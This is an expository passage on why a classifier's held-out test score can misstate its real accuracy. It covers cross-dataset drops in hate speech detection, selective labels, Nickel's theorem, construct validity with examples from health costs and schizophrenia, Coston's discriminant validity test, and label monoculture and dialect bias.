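Testing a classifier on someone else's dataset changes who wrote the posts, when they wrote them and often which site they used, all at once. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, a 2021 review by Yin and Zubiaga, reports that every type of model tested this way had lost accuracy. BERT, then the leading type, lost between 2 and 30 points of macro F1 in one study of four datasets. The losses were smaller between datasets with similar search terms, topics and definitions.

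The problem has persisted. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, trained a multilingual version of BERT on one English dataset and tested it on another. Macro F1 fell from 0.795 on the first dataset to 0.431 on the second. Because 88% of the posts in the second dataset counted as offensive, labelling every post offensive would have scored 0.47. Further training on 500 posts from the second dataset raised the model's score there to 0.51 but lowered its average score on the first to 0.44.

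Ren and colleagues mainly blame the different annotation standards. The first dataset emphasises direct insults, whereas the second dataset's collectors searched for words about identity and counted much indirect discrimination that contained no swearing. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the standards from that of the unusual mix of posts. It also relied on an approximate translation between the two sets of labels and used an old model.

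Other recent results are less discouraging. In *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025), bigger models did better on datasets they had not trained on. In *PersonaHate* (2026), the best of the detectors trained on synthetic examples passed 70% F1 on three of four benchmarks, despite the benchmarks' different labelling schemes. *xList-Hate* (2026) reports that models trained directly on a dataset's labels usually score highest on that dataset, but several do noticeably worse on others, while models that work through a checklist lose less performance. The size of the loss therefore depends on the method and on the pair of datasets. The owner of the invented site would have to label some comments from the new site to measure it.

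### Outcomes that nobody saw

Sometimes the comments or people that matter most have no labels, because an earlier decision prevented anyone from observing the outcome. A bank that denies a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it, and a court that detains a defendant never learns whether they would have returned for a hearing. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

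Take 1,000 defendants with identical files, showing the same age, charge and criminal record. The judge also hears things that are not in the file, such as whether a relative has offered to drive the defendant to court. She releases 600, of whom 60 miss their hearings, and detains the other 400. Suppose 160 of those 400 would have missed theirs if released.

| | Number | Would miss the hearing | Rate |
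|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 600 | 60 (observed) | 10% |
| Detained | 400 | 160 (never observed) | 40% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 220 | 22% |

A classifier trained on released defendants will estimate that this group has a 10% risk of missing a hearing. A held-out test on other released defendants will confirm the estimate, since about 10% of them miss their hearings too. If the court then trusts the classifier and releases all 1,000, more than twice as many people as predicted will miss their hearings.

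The court can't detect the mistake from its records, because they contain no outcomes for the 160 people it detained. Without further assumptions, it can conclude only that the rate for the whole group is between 6% (if every detained person would have come) and 46% (if none would have). Ten times as many records would not narrow this range. A bank with the same problem can narrow it by granting a small random share of the loans it would normally refuse. A court has much less freedom to experiment, but if cases are assigned to judges at random, it can compare strict judges with lenient ones.

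The discussion site would create the same problem if it labelled only comments that members had reported. Abuse in parts of the site where nobody uses the report button would be missing from both the training and the test data.

### Nickel's theorem

Nickel (2024) proves in *No free delivery service* that, for an important class of problems, statistical methods can't make up for unobserved cases. The proof concerns passively collected data, which people generate by using a social system, without a researcher deciding which cases to record. A film site, for instance, has ratings for the films its members happened to watch and uses them to predict how they would rate all the others.

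The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The data form a table, for instance with a row for each member and a column for each film. Every cell has one true value, without noise, and the value can be any number.
- Only some cells are visible, and they are very unevenly distributed. A few members and films have a great many ratings, while most have few (a power law).
- The claim to be tested covers all cells equally, including the invisible ones.
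- Nothing else is known about the true table except that its rank is at most k. All tables that satisfy this and match the visible cells count as equally likely.

The rank is roughly the number of separate tastes needed to explain the ratings. Suppose there are two, so that a member's rating is *a* times how funny the film is plus *b* times how frightening it is. A member has rated only one film, which scores 1 on both, and gave it a 4, so *a* + *b* = 4. The member may love comedy and be indifferent to horror (*a* = 4, *b* = 0), or the reverse (*a* = 0, *b* = 4). For a film that scores 0 for funny and 1 for frightening, the first possibility predicts a rating of 0 and the second a 4. The prediction equals *b*, which could be any number, and the site has no other rating by this member to check it against.

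Nickel shows that this happens throughout the table unless the visible cells are dense enough that every member and every film belongs to a core in which each has at least k visible ratings connecting it to others in the core. Otherwise, the chance that an estimate from the visible cells comes within any chosen distance of the true average error is zero. This is true for every model and every way of calculating the estimate, including methods that give extra weight to rare kinds of cases to correct for uneven sampling.

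Because ratings are so uneven, the part of the ratings table where a test can be valid shrinks quickly as tastes become more complex (higher rank k). With figures that match a well-known dataset of book ratings, the share of users with enough ratings is at most (8/k)^2.38, which is 59% for k = 10, 11% for k = 20 and 0.2% for k = 100. This share can also differ between groups. In MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings, a test at rank 60 could be valid for 67% of technicians but only 14% of homemakers.

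Nickel also used MovieLens to show that the problem matters in practice. Nickel constructed 100 different tables of rank 50 that all matched the visible ratings almost perfectly, so all of them would pass any test on those ratings. But the tables disagreed widely on the invisible ratings. The median difference between two tables was between 23% and 49% of the full range of values, depending on the pair.

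The theorem is about pairs, so it does not directly apply to a classifier that judges single comments by their text. It would be relevant to predicting which members would feel harassed by which comments. The main proof does not cover yes-or-no outcomes, although Nickel sketches how to extend it to them. The theorem also does not rule out claims about pairs like those already observed, or about members and films within a dense enough core.

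The most debatable assumption is that all matching tables are equally likely, however extreme their values. Someone who assumes that tastes are moderate, or that similar people like similar films, can exclude many of these tables. Nickel answers that the test would then depend on an assumption about the world that cannot be checked with the same data. A held-out test is valuable because it normally works without such assumptions.

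### Choosing what to observe

With active collection, researchers decide which cases to observe and draw them at random from the population that the claim covers. Hoeffding's inequality then applies again, regardless of the model or the complexity of the world, so the theorem's difficulty no longer arises. But for a table with millions of rows and columns, nobody has the resources to collect ratings for a random sample of cells large enough to cover everyone. Gathering more passive data is a bad substitute, because most of it concerns members and films that already have many ratings. Nickel suggests choosing new observations where they would enlarge the dense core, and sharing the work among many contributors.

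This is much easier for a single website. The owner of the discussion site can draw 2,000 comments at random from everything posted next month and pay the firm to label them. The share of harassment may be much lower than in the original test set, where 30% of comments had that label. If the true share is 1%, a classifier with the same recall (80%) and false positive rate (just under 6%) will have a precision of about 12%, down from 86%. Precision falls because there are far more harmless comments for each harassing one, even though the classifier recognises both kinds as well as before.

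*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sampled 20,000 tweets at random for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries, from all tweets posted on September 21, 2022. Three annotators labelled each tweet. On average, only 0.7% were hateful. The researchers then tested publicly available detectors, all from 2024 or earlier. Average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall, was 9.4% on the random tweets and 40% on existing academic datasets.

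These two figures are not directly comparable, since average precision also falls when the category is rarer. A detector that ranked tweets at random would get about 0.7% on the new data, so 9.4% is far better than guessing. Rarity explains only part of the gap, because detectors did better in languages and countries where academic datasets cover the same targets of hate as real tweets do. Political hate, for example, was much more common on Twitter than in most of the datasets. The estimates are also uncertain, because samples of 20,000 tweets contained only between 31 (Kenya) and 430 (India) hateful ones.

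The low precision means moderators would have to review many tweets that aren't hateful. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that to catch more than 80% of hateful tweets with the best public detectors, moderators would have to review at least a tenth of all tweets. In English, that would have been about 5.1 million tweets on that day.

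## Whether the labels record the phenomenon

A random sample of next month's comments would remove most of the sampling problems, but someone would still have to label the comments. The claim about the phenomenon therefore also depends on the second premise, that the labels record harassment.

### Constructs and proxies

Nobody can observe harassment directly, so the site has to use something observable in its place, which researchers call a proxy. The firm's label is one proxy. A complaint from the person who received the comment would be another, and so would a moderator's decision to delete it.

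Proxy labels often include cases that don't belong to the construct. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, gives the example of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which wanted an algorithm to flag fraudulent benefit claims. Fraud requires intent, which is hard to establish, so the department used inaccurate claims as a proxy. But people also make honest mistakes on forms, so an algorithm can predict inaccuracies very well without distinguishing these people from fraudsters.

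Construct validity is the degree to which a measure reflects the construct its users intend it to measure. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955 for tests of qualities such as anxiety, where there is no agreed right answer to check a score against. They proposed checking whether scores behave as a theory of the quality predicts. If a questionnaire measures anxiety, for instance, people should score higher the day before surgery than on holiday. When such a prediction fails, the questionnaire or the theory may be wrong, and it can take further studies to find out which.

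Samuel Messick later argued that validity belongs to a particular interpretation and use of a score rather than to the test itself, and that judging validity includes considering the consequences of that use. By that standard, the firm's labels could be valid for deciding which comments a moderator should read first but not for estimating how much harassment women on the site receive.

In 2021, Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied these ideas to fairness in machine learning. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to the Fairlearn software package for assessing AI systems, summarises their version. Jacobs and Wallach separate validity from reliability, which is roughly whether repeated measurements give the same result. A reliable label can still be wrong. For example, if the firm's rulebook treats every swear word as harassment, its annotators may consistently mislabel a good deal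 of friendly banter.

### Five kinds of validity

Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven parts. Face validity, the weakest, requires only that the results look plausible at a glance. Hypothesis validity concerns whether the measurements lead to hypotheses worth investigating. The other five matter more for a classifier.

A measure has content validity if it covers the whole construct and nothing else. A harassment rulebook that lists insults and threats but leaves out publishing someone's home address covers too little. The firm also labels comments one at a time, which can miss harassment that spans many comments. A member who writes "hello again" to the same stranger forty times may be harassing them, even if no single comment looks bad. Content validity also suffers when people disagree about what counts as harassment, because a rulebook that covers one group's idea of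 it will leave out part of another's.

Researchers check convergent validity by comparing a measure with others that are already well supported. For a classifier that detects depression from people's posts, they could use clinical interviews with the same people. The comparison is useful only to the extent that the measures are independent, because two firms that label the posts using the same rulebook will probably agree even where both are wrong.

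Discriminant validity requires that the measure doesn't simply pick up something else. Depression often occurs together with anxiety or chronic pain, so a classifier for depression might really be finding people with one of those conditions. Coston points out that this matters for patients because the best treatment may differ. Depression scores should correlate somewhat with anxiety, so the check is whether the correlation is about as strong as expected under the theory.

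Predictive validity means that the measure predicts other things that the construct should affect. If the harassment classifier works, members who receive many flagged comments should be more likely to mute people or leave the site than similar members who receive few. Despite the name, a good held-out score does not establish predictive validity, because it shows only that the classifier predicts the held-out labels.

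Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the measure. Suppose the site trains its classifier on members' complaints and deletes whatever it flags. Members may learn that complaining about an opponent is a good way to silence them, and the complaints will then be weaker evidence of harassment than before. Some measurement theorists prefer to discuss such effects separately from validity, but here the effects change the labels themselves.

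### How far 90% can be from the truth

Imagine that somebody could see the construct and check the firm's labels against it. Let *a* be the share of comments for which the label is correct, and *b* the share for which the classifier matches the label. Let *s* be the share for which both hold. Every comment then falls into one of four groups:

| | Classifier matches the label | Classifier departs from the label |
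|---|---|---|
| Label is correct | s | a − s |
| Label is wrong | b − s | 1 − a − b + s |

With only two categories, the classifier is right about harassment when it matches a correct label and also when it departs from a wrong one. Its match with the construct, *m*, is the sum of those two groups:

m = s + (1 − a − b + s) = 1 − a − b + 2s

The test split supplies *b* but says nothing about *s*. Since no group can have a negative share, *s* is at least a + b − 1 and at most the smaller of *a* and *b*. Putting these limits into the formula gives, as long as *a* and *b* add up to at least 1:

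a + b − 1 ≤ m ≤ 1 − |a − b|

Suppose that 85% of the firm's labels are correct (*a* = 0.85) and the classifier's output matches 90% of the labels (*b* = 0.90). The classifier is then right about whether a comment is harassment in 75% to 95% of cases. In the test set of 2,000 comments, 300 labels are wrong, and the classifier's output differs from the label on 200 comments. If those 200 labels are all correct, the classifier is wrong about those comments and the 300 mislabeled ones, which leaves 1,500 right. If those 200 labels are all wrong, the classifier is wrong only about the other 100 mislabeled comments, which leaves 1,900 right.

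The test split can't show where in this range the classifier falls. If the two kinds of error were unrelated, the match would be 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 78%, but they are usually related. When annotators make errors from tiredness or a slip of the mouse, the classifier has no pattern to learn and tends to disagree with the wrong labels, which raises its match with harassment. When the errors follow a rule, the classifier can learn the rule and repeat them. Here *b* is larger than *a*, so the classifier must repeat at least 100 of the firm's 300 errors. That could hardly happen by chance, so some of the errors must follow a pattern that the training labels share.

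The range is wide enough that the rival classifier may be the better detector despite its lower score. It agrees with 88% of the labels, but it could be right about harassment anywhere from 73% to 97% of the time.

Accuracy also does not show the direction of the errors. If all 300 wrong labels were on harassing comments that the firm labelled harmless, the test set would contain 900 harassing comments instead of 600. The classifier found 480 of the 600 labelled as harassing, and at most 80 of the other 300 would be among its apparent false alarms. Its recall for harassment would therefore be between 53% and 62%, not the 80% measured with the firm's labels.

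To narrow the range, the site needs a better measure for at least some of the comments. A panel could read the whole exchange around each one and talk to the people involved. If it did this for 300 random comments and the classifier matched its verdict on 240, the estimated agreement rate would be 80%, give or take 4.5 points. This would still be agreement with a panel's judgement, which could be questioned too, but the panel would know much more about each case than the firm's annotators did.

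### Health spending in place of illness

US health systems use commercial programs to find patients with complex needs and give them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a widely used one. The program predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and the health systems used the prediction as a measure of how ill the patient was.

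Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and White patients who had the same risk score from the program. The Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Because access to care was unequal, the health system spent less on them than on White patients, so a low predicted cost could hide a serious condition. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

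Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one sees specialists regularly and costs $10,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $7,000. A program predicts both figures exactly. If the health system offers help to everyone with a predicted cost above $9,000, only the first patient gets it. A held-out test would find no error, because it compares the predictions with the patients' actual spending rather than with how ill they are.

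Spending is a reasonable proxy for illness, since sick people generally cost more than healthy ones. Obermeyer and colleagues note that it seemed to work well by some measures of predictive accuracy. An overall check of convergent validity could therefore have missed the problem, which appears only in comparisons of equally expensive patients from different groups. For another purpose, such as forecasting an insurer's budget for next year, spending would be the right label.

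The study cites industry estimates that such programs reach roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. Stoyanovich and Wood reprint part of it in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a reader for their university course, with a comment by Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus. Kusner and Loftus attribute the lower spending to systemic racism that has impeded Black patients' access to treatment. They recommend drawing a causal model of how need, access and cost affect one another, because whoever draws it has to state what the data leave out. Such a model would have made access harder to overlook, though the data alone could not have confirmed that the model was right.

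### Followers in place of patients

Researchers who want to detect mental illness from social media seldom have access to diagnoses, so they look for public behaviour that might indicate one. Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, tested three such proxies for schizophrenia:

- following the Twitter account of a support organisation for people with schizophrenia and their carers
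- posting on Twitter that one has a diagnosis of schizophrenia
- posting this and convincing two psychiatrists, who read the post together with the ten before it and the ten after it

For each proxy, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish these people from other Twitter users with similar numbers of posts and followers. The classifiers used the frequency of common words and phrases, and categories of words that psychologists associate with emotion and thought.

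The researchers also recruited 88 patients whom clinicians had diagnosed with schizophrenia, and 55 healthy volunteers. They trained a fourth classifier on 80% of this group and kept the other 29 people (20 patients and nine volunteers) to test all four classifiers. The table also gives each classifier's accuracy in cross-validation, a repeated form of held-out testing in which each part of the training data is used in turn as the test set.

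| Source of the labels in Ernala and colleagues' study | People in the training data | Accuracy in cross-validation | Accuracy on the 29 people | AUC on the 29 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the support account | 1,400 | 89% | 21% | 0.20 |
| Saying one has a diagnosis | 757 | 72% | 48% | 0.38 |
| Saying so and convincing psychiatrists | 260 | 80% | 55% | 0.51 |
| Clinical diagnosis | 114 | 72% | 76% | 0.82 |

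The classifier that scored best on its own labels did worst at telling patients from healthy volunteers. Its AUC of 0.20 means that it usually ranked a patient as less likely to have schizophrenia than a healthy volunteer. None of the classifiers trained on the three proxies was more accurate than calling all 29 people patients, which would have been right 69% of the time.

The words each classifier relied on help explain this. For the first classifier, "mental health", "help" and "illness" were among the strongest signs of schizophrenia, and swearing was a sign against it. These signs fit people interested in mental health, and the followers of a support organisation probably include clinicians, charities and relatives. The patients seldom wrote about such things, and some swore a lot. The third classifier missed a patient who wrote mainly about travel and hobbies. The comparison group probably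 made matters worse. Ernala and colleagues had excluded from it everyone who mentioned schizophrenia, so talk about the illness almost automatically separated the two groups.

The size of the fall is less certain than it looks in the table. The 55% comes from 29 people, so its margin of error is about ±18 points. The platform also changed along with the labels, since the proxy data came from Twitter and 99% of the posts in the patient study came from Facebook. The researchers tried to rule out a platform effect by measuring how similar the language on the two sites was, and got 0.98 out of 1 for patients and 0.84 for volunteers. These scores are weak evidence, because the tweets of the support account's followers scored 0.91 against the patients' posts on a similar measure, and the classifier trained on those tweets failed completely.

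The fourth classifier also had an advantage because it trained on people from the same study. 83% of the patients had supplied Facebook data, against 58% of the volunteers, so the classifier could have done somewhat better just by telling Facebook from Twitter. Comparing only patients and volunteers from Twitter would be fairer. Even so, the mismatch between the words is good evidence that the proxies recorded a willingness to discuss mental illness in public more than the illness itself.

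Most studies in this field could not have noticed such a problem, because they had no diagnosed patients to test on. *Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media* reviewed 75 studies in the field and found no standard process for evaluating their validity.

### Coston's test

Ernala and colleagues could see what had gone wrong because they had both patients and a list of influential words. Coston offers a statistical test of discriminant validity that needs neither. It compares how well a classifier predicts what Coston calls permissible proxies, which are reasonable stand-ins for the construct, with how well it predicts an impermissible proxy, which is something it should not predict. For an admissions classifier, later grades might be the permissible proxies and race might be the impermissible one.

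1. The analyst chooses the proxies in advance and sets aside two portions of data that the classifier has not trained on.
2. On the first portion, the analyst fits a separate curve for each proxy that converts the classifier's score into a probability. This is Platt scaling. The same score might then mean a 60% chance of good grades and a 95% chance that the applicant is white.
3. On the second portion, the analyst calculates a loss for every person and every proxy. One option is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what turned out to be true. A probability of 0.8 costs 0.22, and a probability of 0.2 costs 1.61.
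4. If there is one permissible proxy, the analyst subtracts its loss from that of the impermissible proxy for each person. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which takes account of the sign and relative size of the differences, then shows whether they lean one way by more than chance. If there are several permissible proxies, the analyst ranks all the losses within each person and compares the impermissible proxy's average rank with what random shuffling would produce.
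5. If the classifier predicts the impermissible proxy reliably worse, it passes. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. When the analyst runs several tests, a correction makes the required evidence stricter.

The test presumes that the classifier has failed unless the data show otherwise. A classifier that predicts the impermissible proxy as well as the others should pass only about 5% of the time. A good classifier can easily fail the test if the sample is small.

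Coston tried the test on records of US law students. The classifier used their admission test scores and college grades to predict whether their first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible proxies were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The classifier passed when the impermissible proxy was gender but failed when it was race, which the data record only as white or non-white. For 91% of the students, the classifier predicted race better than any of the permissible proxies. The AUC was 0.89 for race but only 0.63 for first-year grades, which the classifier was trained to predict.

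The race result may arise partly because 93% of the students in the data were white. After step 2, a score that carries no information about anyone would give every student a 93% chance of being white and a 50% chance of above-median grades. For each white student, the loss would be 0.07 for race and 0.69 for grades, so race would look better predicted than grades for 93% of the students.

One of Coston's additional checks appears to show this. With high family income as the impermissible proxy, the classifier's AUC was 0.54, barely above chance, compared with 0.65 for grades. Yet the loss was lower for income than for grades in 92% of cases. About 92% of the students were outside the high-income group. Coston presents step 2 as a protection against differences in how common the outcomes are, but it does not remove the difference here. An analyst could count only how much each loss improves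 on the loss from always predicting the average rate.

The main conclusion about race still holds, because AUC does not depend on how common a category is. The result for a second classifier, which Coston had trained to conceal race, is harder to interpret. It also failed, but its AUC was 0.64 for race, 0.65 for passing the bar exam and about 0.6 for grades, so it's not clear that it predicted race any better than it predicted success.

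The criminal-justice example was COMPAS, a commercial tool that gives defendants a risk score from 1 to 10. Using data from Broward County, Florida, Coston treated re-arrest within two years as the permissible proxy and tested the scores against two impermissible ones, being under 25 and being Black. The AUCs were 0.70 for re-arrest, 0.69 for age and 0.68 for race. COMPAS failed the test for age and narrowly failed it for race, where the p-value was 0.0255 and the corrected threshold was 0.025.

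Unequal group sizes may again partly explain the age result, since even among the quarter of defendants with the highest scores only 31% were under 25. COMPAS narrowly failed the test for race and might have passed with a slightly larger sample, but re-arrest would still not have been a good measure of crime, because many crimes go undetected and the police arrest some groups more often than others for the same behaviour. The test also takes the permissible proxies as given. It covers only the wrong targets that somebody thought of and, in this case, only defendants who had been free to reoffend.

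The discussion site could use the test with swearing as the impermissible proxy and the panel's verdict as the permissible one. If the classifier did not pass even on a large sample, Coston would advise the site to reconsider what it wants to predict before adjusting the classifier. Trying one version after another until one passes would make the test meaningless, for the same reasons that repeated use makes a held-out split less reliable.

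### Who draws the categories

Engineers often call their labels the ground truth. The term has roots in remote sensing, where it meant measurements taken on the ground to check what an instrument had recorded from above. In *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions* (Issues in Science and Technology), Florian Jaton draws on 30 months inside AI teams to argue that the term misleads. The teams Jaton describes constructed their ground truths by deciding what an algorithm should take in and produce, then having people annotate examples accordingly. The same decisions therefore shaped the training data and the test data.

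Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, list some of these decisions: where, when and whom to observe, which features to record, who defines the categories and who assigns them. Even instrument readings depend on such choices. One team that catalogued fresh impact craters on Mars counted a crater as fresh only if the team had pictures of the spot from before and after the impact, so even a very recent crater would not count if there was no earlier picture.

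Their clearest example of how categories affect a score also comes from Mars. A team trained a classifier to sort the planet's surface into 14 types of terrain and reached 74% accuracy. It then merged the 14 types into five broader ones, trained a new classifier on the same pixels, and reached 92%.

Some of this gain comes from merging the categories, because confusions between merged types no longer count as errors. The first classifier got 26 of every 100 pixels wrong. If 18 of those errors were confusions between types that the team later merged, the same outputs would score 92% under the new scheme. The merged categories may also have been easier to learn, and the two accuracy figures don't show how much each effect contributed.

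Neither score is more correct. Högberg and colleagues point out that the choice depends on the purpose, which here was to find a landing site for a rover. If two types of ground are equally safe to land on, merging them does no harm. If one would trap the wheels, the 92% includes mistakes that could end the mission. Similarly, the discussion site could raise its score by merging threats and insults into one category, but its moderators would no longer know which comments to pass to the police.

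Later users of a dataset can't always undo a labelling choice. A popular practice dataset labels mushrooms as edible or poisonous based on a field guide. Its creator put mushrooms of unknown edibility in the poisonous class, and the dataset no longer shows which ones they were. A classifier with a perfect score on it has learned to recognise mushrooms that are either poisonous or of unknown edibility, which is more useful for deciding what to eat than for studying toxins.

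### Whether a construct is more than its labels

If people construct the ground truth and can identify harassment only through someone's judgement, perhaps harassment is whatever the labelling procedure picks out. The labels would then always be correct. In the bound above, *a* would equal 1, the range would shrink to a single value, and the classifier's match with harassment would equal its test score.

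For some categories, the label comes close to defining the phenomenon. A conviction is whatever a court with the proper authority says it is, barring an appeal. The site could likewise define a violation as any comment that the firm's annotators would mark under the current rulebook. The test score would then measure how well the classifier detects violations, but the site could no longer say that violations harm anyone, or that its members suffer fewer of them than the members of another site with a different rulebook.

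People who use labels treat them as correctable. If the firm marks "I'm going to kill you" as harassment and the site then learns that two friends wrote it during a chess game, the site will say that the label was wrong from the start. Health systems could hardly have answered Obermeyer and colleagues by defining illness as expenditure, because the patients with uncontrolled conditions would have been just as ill. People can call a label mistaken only if they have an idea of the construct that goes beyond the labeling procedure.

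That idea also helps researchers choose between labels. *Theory In, Theory Out* (Radford and Joseph, 2020) discusses researchers who want to classify people as liberal or conservative and could label them by either their votes or the political sentiment of their tweets. Radford and Joseph know of no technical tool that can determine which is the better measure. Each label would produce its own training set and held-out score, and the higher score would only show which label is easier to predict.

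Radford and Joseph turn to social theory instead. One theory holds that being a Democrat in the United States means identifying with Democrats, whatever one's views on particular policies. On this theory, someone inferring party membership from tweets should give more weight to whose side a person takes in an argument than to whether they support public health care. Donald Trump campaigned with some liberal positions, they note, and this did not make him a moderate. Another researcher may reject the theory in favour of a different one, and the two theories can then be tested where their predictions differ. No such test would be possible if party identity were defined only as the name of a column in a dataset.

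Cronbach and Meehl's approach works the same way for harassment. Most definitions of harassment imply that it distresses people, gets worse when it persists, and makes targets try to avoid the person responsible. The site can check whether its labels fit these expectations. If members who receive many comments labeled as harassment behave just like everyone else, something is wrong with the labels or with the definition of harassment.

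The objection is strongest where people disagree about the concept. One member may believe that a crude joke about religion is harassment and another that it is fair comment, even though both understand the joke and its effects. Such comments have no single value of *a*, because the labels may match the first member's concept 90% of the time and the second's only 70%. Since the classifier scored 90% on the test, it could match the first member's concept 80% to 100% of the time and the second's 60% to 80%. An average would be accurate for neither member, so the site has to state whose concept of harassment its claim is about.

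## When training and test labels come from one source

After the discussion site decides whose concept of harassment to detect, it still depends on one firm to label both the training and test comments according to that concept.

Label monoculture means that training and test labels come from one source, such as one annotator pool, rulebook, institution or model, and so share its errors. The term has no settled definition in the research literature. The most similar term is "algorithmic monoculture", which Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) use in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, uses that term more loosely for language models replacing human annotators, a meaning much closer to label monoculture.

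### Shared models and shared opinions

Kleinberg and Raghavan model the hiring decisions of two companies that each want one candidate. Each company can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate ranking from a vendor that gives everyone the same list. The companies hire in random order, and each takes the best candidate on its list who is still available. If both use the vendor's list, the second company gets the vendor's second choice, without the independent assessment of the remaining candidates that its own ranking would have provided. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions on the rankings, each company can prefer the vendor's ranking whatever the other does, even though both using it leads to worse hires on average than neither using it. It is unclear how much this matters in practice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) analyses another hiring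 market and concludes that the risk to overall welfare there does not seem grave.

Label monoculture weakens the evidence about a classifier, even if only one website uses it. It can occur together with algorithmic monoculture when several companies train on the same dataset. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask how to stop all the resulting classifiers from failing the same person. Repeating the training with different random choices sometimes helps, but not if the dataset contains nobody like that person. If one comment in 10,000 comes from a small group, a random training set of 8,000 comments has a 45% chance of containing none from that group, and every classifier trained on it may fail the group. More data would solve this problem if the labels were correct, as Cohen and colleagues assume. Under label monoculture, more comments labelled by the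 same firm would contain more of the same errors.

High agreement among annotators is different from shared error. Ten people with nothing in common may all call a death threat harassment because it plainly is. Annotators can also disagree often and still share an error. Suppose each of the firm's annotators has a 70% chance of mistaking a certain friendly phrase for harassment. Two of them will give the same answer only 58% of the time, but a majority vote among five will be wrong 84% of the time.

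Most annotation projects nevertheless aim for agreement between annotators. Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, observes that they do so on the assumption that each item has one true label.

### Three hundred harmless comments

A random split puts different comments in the training and test sets, but the labels in both come from the same process. If the firm consistently makes an error that is predictable from the text of the comments, the classifier can learn that error from the training labels, and the test will score each repetition as correct.

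Suppose 300 of the 600 test comments labelled as harassment are harmless and written in a dialect the firm's annotators do not know. All the other labels are correct. The firm made the same mistake throughout the training comments, so the classifier has learned it and flags all 300.

| | Scored against the firm's labels | Scored against actual harassment |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% (1,800 of 2,000) | 75% (1,500 of 2,000) |
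| Precision | 86% (480 of 560) | 32% (180 of 560) |
| Recall | 80% (480 of 600) | 60% (180 of 300) |
| False positive rate | 6% (80 of 1,400) | 22% (380 of 1,700) |
| Accuracy of always answering "no" | 70% | 85% |

The classifier still flags 560 comments. The firm also labelled 480 of these as harassment, but 300 of those are the harmless dialect comments, which leaves 180 real cases. With the 80 earlier false alarms, 380 of the flagged comments are harmless. The classifier's 75% accuracy is the worst case under the earlier bound for labels that are 85% correct, and it is lower than the accuracy of a program that never flags anything.

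A bigger test would not help, because more labels from the same firm only narrow the margin of error around 90%. If carelessness had caused the 300 errors instead, the classifier would have had no pattern to copy, and its measured accuracy would have been up to 15 points lower. The lower score would at least have given the engineers a reason to check the labels, which a consistent error may not do.

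Statistical models of annotation do not solve this problem by themselves. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats labelling as measurement and divides the variation in labels into parts due to the item, the annotator and the context. This can help a manager find ambiguous comments or unusually strict annotators. But if all the firm's annotators misread the dialect in the same way, their labels will look the same as if the comments really were harassment, and distinguishing the two cases requires information from outside the firm.

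### Dialect in real labels

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied a very similar case in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. They examined two widely used collections of tweets, both labelled by crowd-workers from one company, Figure Eight. They used the words in each tweet to estimate how likely it was to be in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. This estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the first collection, of about 25,000 tweets, and 0.35 with the label "abusive" in the second, of about 100,000.

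They then trained a classifier on each collection. The first was 91.4% accurate on held-out tweets. It flagged 46.3% of the tweets in African American English that annotators had not labelled offensive, against 9.0% of such tweets in the English more typical of white users. Comparing accuracy alone would have missed this disparity, because the classifier was more accurate on tweets in African American English (94.3%) than on the others (87.5%).

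Both sets of figures can be right because annotators labelled so many of the dialect's tweets as offensive. If the classifier flagged 46.3% of the tweets without that label but misclassified only 5.7% of all tweets in the dialect, the tweets without the label made up at most about 12% of the total, and those with it at least about 88%. That share is high partly because the collection's makers had searched Twitter for terms from a database of hate speech.

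The 46.3% comes from the held-out labels, so a test split can reveal this part of the problem if someone calculates the false positive rate for each dialect. It can't show how many of the other 88% deserved their label. To investigate that, Sap and colleagues had new workers label 1,351 tweets from the two collections, collecting five annotations per tweet. One group saw only the tweets. Another was told which dialect each tweet was probably in, and a third was also told to consider the author's likely race. The first group answered that an African American English tweet could offend someone 42.5% of the time, compared with 33.1% for the second group and 30.1% for the third.

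In the experiment, the labels depended on what the annotators knew about a tweet's author. The experiment does not establish which labels were right, since some annotators may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge. It also provides little evidence of how speakers of the dialect would have labelled the tweets, because three quarters of the annotators described themselves as white.

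Testing the classifier on another dataset might not have exposed the problem. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of tweets and found evidence of systematic racial bias in all five. If two datasets share a bias, a classifier trained on one can score well on the other and still be biased.

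### Why annotators give the same wrong answer

Annotators who never meet can share errors because the same customer instructs, checks and pays them. Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Discipline and Label*, describe an industry that treats annotators as interchangeable. The customer, often in another country, writes the instructions and frequently supplies the model answers used to train annotators. Many annotators are poorly paid and have no way to question the categories, so they try to guess which answer the customer wants.

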